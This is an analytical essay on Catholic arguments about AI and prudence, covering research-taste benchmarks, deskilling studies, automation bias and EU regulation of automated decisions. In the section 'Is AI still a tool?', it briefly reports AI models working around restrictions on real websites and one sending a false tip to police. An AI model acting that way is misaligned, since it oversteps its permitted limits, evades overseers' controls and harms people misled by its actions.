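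A model's proofs do not settle whether it understands them. To argue that it does not, the group relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room with a book of Chinese phrases. People outside pass in questions, and the person looks up which characters to send back. The answers are good enough that everyone outside believes someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concludes that producing the right symbols is different from understanding what they mean.

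No proof could refute this argument, because it assumes perfect performance from the start. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for expecting a machine to fail at anything. The AI Research Group sometimes moves from the claim that AI has no inner life to the claim that it will struggle with abstract ideas and unfamiliar situations, and this second claim has aged badly. Elsewhere, the group more carefully warns against measuring intelligence by performance, in which it expects that AI "may come to easily outpace us" without acquiring a person's dignity. Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on what a system can do, will reject this separation of performance from dignity. The group is aware of the disagreement, since it lists functionalism among the theories of the person that it opposes.

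Scherz's own argument about discovery, which is older and narrower, appears in "The Displacement of Human Judgment in Science," published in *Persons Without Qualities* (2019), a special issue of Social Research that he edited with Joseph Davis. After the Human Genome Project, some commentators predicted that algorithms searching through data would replace scientists who start from a hypothesis. Scherz argues that the results were disappointing and that enthusiasts had misunderstood how much research depends on human judgment and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully put into words. In *Phronesis and Automated Science*, whose title uses Aristotle's term for prudence, Ratti similarly argues that machine learning in biology depends on human beings and cannot be the basis of an automated science.

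Data-driven research has since had a large success in biology with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the AI Research Group itself praises it. A harder test of Scherz's view is whether AI can exercise the judgment he thought scientists could not hand over.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that judgment with eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next until it runs out of computing time. Because a separate agent handles the coding, the test does not simply reward good programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same scheme, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt at each became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, reaching the experts' scores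 with less than half the computing. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is above the best human attempts, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much.

This weakens the view that designing and interpreting experiments requires a human. But Sherburn also counts the ability to pick interesting problems as part of research taste, and *TasteVal* sets the problem in advance.

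Models do less well at judging which research is worth doing. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell well short on concrete ideas.

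Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly. Human judgment is also less reliable here than talk of practical wisdom suggests. Anthropic's researchers agreed with other researchers only 53 percent of the time, little better than chance, before they discussed their ratings and dropped those they felt unsure about. The models' shortfall is a measured gap in skill that later models may close, so it is weak support for the claim that a machine could never choose what is worth pursuing.

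### Answering for a decision

The AI Research Group defines responsible agency as voluntary action that is freely chosen, informed by reason and aimed at human goods. Someone who acts responsibly can also answer to others for the action. The group argues that AI lacks responsible agency because it cannot consciously reflect on the meaning and direction of what it does. The group limits this claim to current AI and the main ways of building it today.

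A man kept in jail until his trial is owed an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise and who will bear some of the blame if the decision was wrong. A model can output reasons, but it has no job to lose and no property with which to pay compensation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't need anyone to answer for it in this way, because it is correct whoever found it and a computer can check it. The claim about responsibility holds even if the group is mistaken about consciousness, so it is easier to defend than the metaphysical claims around it.

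However, the argument requires only that somebody be responsible for a system of decisions. It leaves open whether a person must make each one, so it proves less than the group wants. A manufacturer is responsible for its airbags although no person decides when each one inflates, and a hospital could likewise be responsible for an automatic referral. A published formula can even be easier to challenge than a judge's hunch, since the defendant's lawyer can see which factors counted and by how much.

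The group replies that institutions tend to use algorithms to escape blame. An official who faces an angry citizen can end the conversation by saying that the system decided, whether or not the official could have helped. Without a right of appeal, the citizen loses the chance to find a sympathetic person who will put in a good word. Scherz adds a loss in health care that no appeal could repair. *Data Ethics, AI, and Accompaniment* holds that continual surveillance and scoring can undermine personal encounter and accompaniment, the practice of staying with people through their troubles, so that even a patient who gets the right referral from a system may have nobody who knows her.

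### Informing or controlling

These dangers are serious only if people hand decisions over to models. A reviewer in the journal *Theology* doubts that they do. The reviewer finds *Tomorrow's Troubles* useful but prone to hyperbole, and asks whether predictive models control people or simply inform them. Scherz describes a case in which someone refused to override an algorithm's advice, with tragic results, and the reviewer wonders whether that is normal or a terrible aberration. Brians (2023), reviewing the book for *Reading Religion*, is more favourable but also doubts that the control is real, and reads Scherz as showing that algorithmic governance promises a total control over the future that it can never achieve.

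Being predictable does not by itself make anyone less free. The AI Research Group illustrates this with a comparison that Jesuits used in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Someone can predict roughly how many sixes will come up in thousands of throws of a die, but each throw remains open. Likewise, an accurate forecast of how many defendants will miss their trials does not control any of them, and any control must come from what officials do with the forecast.

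Some of the evidence supports Scherz. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reason to doubt it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors and others, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 45 percent. However, the experimenters planted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, and the Swedish trial suggests that radiologists can find more cancers with AI even if they sometimes accept its mistakes.

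In other settings, people ignore the model's predictions. Stevenson (2018) studied Kentucky after a law required judges to consult a risk score before deciding on pretrial release. The share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Hiring managers overrode their tests often enough to harm their own interests. The reviewer in *Theology* is therefore right that models do not generally control people's decisions, but the tragic case in Scherz's book is not an anomaly either.

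How far people defer to a model probably depends on what happens to them when they don't. An official who releases a defendant despite a high risk score, and turns out to be wrong, will have to explain the decision to a superior and perhaps to a newspaper. One who detains the defendant because of the score will seldom have to explain anything, since nobody can observe whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released.

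## How should AI be designed and governed if prudence is to guide decisions?

Aquinas held that people acquire prudence by exercising it, so a machine that takes over a decision can also take away the practice people need to make it well. Scholars call the loss of an ability to a machine deskilling. They first used the word for workers whose craft the assembly line had broken into simple motions, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor later applied it to moral abilities. In an interview for ThinkND's *Catholicism's Humanist Perspective on AI* (2026), Scherz said that using prudence and skill with some independence makes work enjoyable, and he feared that AI could make every job like that of a warehouse worker who goes wherever a machine directs.

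The AI Research Group does not think all deskilling is bad. Metal tools made flint knapping unnecessary, and few people regret that. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will spare people a mental effort they need for the best kind of life, yet almost nobody today would give up writing. The group concludes that people living through such a change can rarely tell which losses will matter.

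### Three classes of task

The group is "skeptical that there is any universal rule" for distinguishing harmless from harmful deskilling. It sorts tasks by how much caution they call for.

| Class | Marks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low caution | Simple and repetitive, with the same procedure each time and little connection to the purpose of the work | Tightening a bolt on an assembly line |
| High caution | Technical, closer to the purpose of the work, with much room to improve and a need for harder thinking | Mental arithmetic |
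| Never wholly handed over | Great scope for judgment, creativity, empathy, practical wisdom and critical thinking | Most crafts, repair work and professions |

Even the first class has exceptions. Tightening a bolt is an achievement for a patient relearning to use tools, and a shop clerk's friendly greeting has a value that a robot's lacks. Whoever decides whether to automate a task must therefore first consider who is doing it and why. The third class is also very broad. Doctors fill in forms and also decide what to tell dying patients, so the scheme works better for single tasks than for whole professions.

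The group's argument is most strained when applied to driving. It says that driving teaches people patience, courtesy and care for pedestrians because drivers can kill, and that self-driving cars would end this training. Pedestrians might object that they never agreed to bear the risk. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work with the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human crash rates and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The moral benefits of driving would have to be very large to justify that difference, and people can learn patience in other ways.

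### What researchers have measured

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors studied had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

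Reliance on AI may not explain all of this fall. The study was observational, so patients or working conditions could have changed between the two periods. The centres did become busier, going from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, 734 of them with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but a lower one than before AI arrived. Tired doctors or healthier patients could have lowered both later figures.

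The Polish study measured attention and a trained eye, which are quite different from prudence. Research on pilots has tested skills closer to prudence. The AI Research Group admires airlines because their pilots typically use the autopilot for cruising and do the harder work of take-off and landing themselves. But Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills remained fairly good after years of automation. The pilots had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The researchers suggested that pilots keep these abilities by staying mentally engaged while the automation flies, in which case an occasional manual landing will not be enough to maintain them.

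Beginners have more at stake than experts because they have not yet learned the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hinting version by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the hint group did about as well as the group without AI. Both versions ran on the same model, so the difference came from the tool's design.

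The evidence supports the group's concern about skill. None of these studies measured whether anyone became less just or wise, so the group's concern about virtue is still a reasonable guess.

### Designing for skill and control

The Turkish hints fit one of the AI Research Group's design principles, that AI should complement human skills and not replace them. The group takes much of its design advice from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. He treats automation and human control as separate scales, so a designer can aim for a high level of both, whereas engineers often assume that more automation means less human control.

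His example is the pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. When the patient presses a button, the pump delivers a small dose of an opioid, then cannot deliver another for a set number of minutes. Staff can monitor how much the patient has used. The patient decides when the pain is bad enough, since nobody else can feel it, and the pump prevents an overdose, which a drowsy patient could not reliably do. The group accepts that the designer has built their own goal, safety, into the pump. It approves in this case but warns that more automation generally gives designers more power over users' goals.

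AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the group's example of AI doing something people cannot. Nobody can work out the shape of a large protein from its amino acid sequence alone. AlphaFold finds patterns in the database of shapes scientists have already solved, and researchers use its predictions to study biology and look for cures. The group says that it augments researchers and does not replace them. That is true of biologists in general, but AlphaFold now does part of the job of those who specialised in working out protein shapes by experiment. So whether a program complements or replaces a skill depends on how broadly one describes the skill.

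The third example is the AI scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. Doctors using electronic records had to type while patients talked, and a scribe lets them look at the patient again. In a trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025), 238 doctors received one of two scribes or neither. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by about a tenth relative to having no scribe, and the other made no clear difference.

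The group sees "no particular human excellence" in filling out a chart. But it also argues that students learn a subject by writing about it and that people who stop writing will lose the ability to judge a text. A doctor may notice while writing a note that the symptoms don't fit the diagnosis. Hospitals could keep most of the benefit by letting the scribe record the conversation and having the doctor write the assessment.

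The group also wants designers to avoid making AI seem human. It argues that human-like chatbots confuse people about what they are dealing with, give companies a way to influence users through their emotions, and make it easier to think that a machine can replace a worker. Scherz developed this point when he addressed the US Catholic bishops in November 2025. He said that a chatbot companion becomes "a reflection of the user", whereas friends and relatives push back when someone is wrong (Christian, 2025, *AI offers the church an ‘evangelical opportunity,’ scholar tells U.S. bishops*). In Aquinas's terms, a companion that always agrees gives its user no practice in docility, the readiness to learn from others.

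In the same address, Scherz said that AI needs "prudent judgment" and grouped its ethical problems under justice, encounter and work. He told the bishops that AI could improve medical records and help pupils with rote drills, but he warned priests against letting it write their homilies.

### Is AI still a tool?

The AI Research Group tells designers to make sure that AI programs "remain tools", but adds that they are always tools. These remarks are consistent if the first is about how people treat AI and the second is about what it is. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for an independent agent may not notice that a company is using it to manipulate them.

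The word is harder to apply to the AI agents of 2026, though some evidence still supports it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. But *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

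The harm in these cases came from the means, which the models chose, although the group could reply that people still set the goals. Someone who gives an agent a goal may learn only afterwards what it did, unlike a person using a hammer, who chooses every blow. Calling the agent a tool rightly keeps the responsibility with the company, but it does little to help an engineer decide what the agent may access or change, or when it must stop and ask.

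Scherz himself had found the tool model inadequate. In *AI as Person, Paradigm, and Structure*, Scherz (2024) argues that AI has led theologians beyond the "instrumentalist" view of technology, which treats a machine as a means that people use well or badly. Theologians now also ask whether AI has the qualities of a person, how it affects its users' character, and how it becomes part of structures of sin, the Catholic term for social arrangements that make wrongdoing normal. They have answered with principles, communities and virtues. Scherz concludes that none of these answers fully meets the concerns and that moral theology is still looking for a replacement for the instrumentalist view. The group's account of deskilling helps because it covers how technology changes its users, but the group's advice to keep AI a tool returns to the instrumentalist view.

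In the ThinkND interview, Scherz said he was less afraid of a superintelligence than of people overestimating AI and using it where it fails or degrades human experience. The incidents at Anthropic only partly match this fear. The company gave its models more access than it could control, but the models were capable enough to get around the restrictions.

### A score that changed its purpose

Louisiana's TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Gain Enhanced Re-entry) score estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. Its designers meant it to help prison staff choose courses and support that would prepare people for release. But under a state law that took effect in August 2024, only prisoners with a low-risk score may go before the parole board.

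Richard Webster (2025) reported in ProPublica what this meant for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old man. Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, prison officials told him in a letter that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. The score counts facts such as criminal record, work history and age at first arrest, so nothing he had done in prison could lower it.

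The AI Research Group uses the case to show that some decisions call for prudent judgment "or simply a deference to hope". One can object to the law without disputing the score's accuracy, even if, as a critic could argue, formulas usually predict reoffending better than boards do. A moderate risk may justify offering someone drug treatment without justifying the refusal of a hearing. Legislators decided to use the score for both purposes without having to consider Alexander. A board could have considered the score along with his age, his eyesight and his record in prison.

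The group's main proposals for governance would have helped him. It wants people to know when an AI system is judging them and roughly how the system works. It also wants human judgment from the start in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes can be catastrophic, and a right of appeal against harmful results. The group supports its case for transparency with an old distinction between two kinds of ignorance. People are not to blame for acting on what they know when an institution has withheld information from them, but an official is at fault for avoiding finding out what a score measures, whether out of laziness or because the answer might be awkward.

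### How European law compares

The European Union has already written some of this into law. Its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive on police and prisons lets legislatures authorise automated decisions only if the person can at least obtain human intervention. Louisiana's law does not offer this to someone in Alexander's position.

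The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use in policing, welfare and migration. Designers must enable a human overseer to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of AI's role in it. These rules come close to what the group wants, but the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only apply rules written by people, so it may not cover some systems that concern the group, such as a simple points score.

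The group complains that the Act deals with manipulation only in high-risk fields and so leaves out advertising and video games. In fact, the Act bans manipulative techniques in any field if they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but ordinary advertising will seldom reach that threshold, so most of the complaint stands. The group also calls the Act's promise of transparency an aspiration, because officials have not yet decided how much explanation will be enough.

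Europeans will have to wait for much of this because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay matters because hospitals and courts already use predictive scores. It would matter little if Scherz were right that society has many years to work out how to control AI, which he told ThinkND is because new technologies take a long time to change an economy.

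### The overseer who only signs

A law can require a human to take part in a decision without ensuring that the person exercises any judgment. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that computers at the American insurer Cigna flagged claims that did not match a list of approved tests for each diagnosis. Company doctors then rejected the claims in batches, turning down more than 300,000 over two months in 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system speeds up payment for routine care. Appeals offered little protection, since the company expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

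In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Worse, the overseer's presence reassures the public about a system that nobody is really checking. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

This objection is serious for the AI Research Group, which says much more about why a human should be involved than about what that person needs. The EU's highest court addressed part of the problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having a clerk sign the refusal.

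Agencies could also test the people who review an algorithm's recommendations. Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a welfare office could likewise plant wrong recommendations. It could also record how long reviewers spend on each case and what happens after they override the algorithm. Tracking overrides matters because most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did. An appeal is most likely to improve a decision when the reviewer gains information the system lacked, as a parole board would have by meeting Alexander.

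### From individuals to institutions

Law & Liberty's reviewer doubts that prudence can do as much for a society as for a person. The review is of *Tomorrow's Troubles*, which Scherz published before the group made its proposals about AI. The reviewer welcomes the book's attempt to find a balance between rule by expert managers and free markets, but predicts that most Americans would find anything more radical too strange to understand. A government has no single mind that could decide, as an anxious reader can, to stop comparing possible futures.

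Subsidiarity is the group's best answer, since it places decisions with people who can know the particulars. AI tends to move decisions away from them, because a small hospital or town can seldom afford to build its own system and so buys one from a distant company, which then shapes how its staff work. The group lists ways to spread power more widely, such as open-source models, smaller specialised systems and broader ownership of AI companies. One idea, which it calls purely hypothetical, is to give citizens dividend-paying shares that they might not be allowed to sell. To show that large firms can work differently, the group cites Mondragón, a federation of 81 Spanish co-operatives that grew out of Catholic social teaching and has about 70,000 employees.

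The group's own examples show that smaller institutions are not always better. AlphaFold came from Google DeepMind, one of the world's richest laboratories. TIGER was a state programme, and state legislators turned it against prisoners without any pressure from Washington or Silicon Valley. Subsidiarity is still a reason to prefer the parole board to the legislature in Alexander's case, because the board could have heard from him.

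Pope Leo XIV took up similar themes in *Magnifica humanitas*, his May 2026 letter on AI. According to the University of Notre Dame's summary, Scherz reads the pope as focused on who controls the technology, not as calling for a ban. Catholic experts praised the letter for judging AI by principles such as subsidiarity and the common good, according to the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026). In the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame experts respond to Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical Magnifica humanitas*, the computer scientist Nitesh Chawla says developers should keep audit logs, check how well a system performs for different groups, and give people a way to seek redress. An inspector could verify each of these measures, but would find it harder to verify that officials are being prudent.

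The AI Research Group admits that some of its ideas on design and decentralisation may contradict one another, and it leaves concrete policy to citizens, programmers, businesspeople and politicians. Its belief in subsidiarity gives it good reason to do so. But those people will disagree about how much accuracy or money to give up for the sake of human judgment, and the group gives them no way to settle the disagreement.
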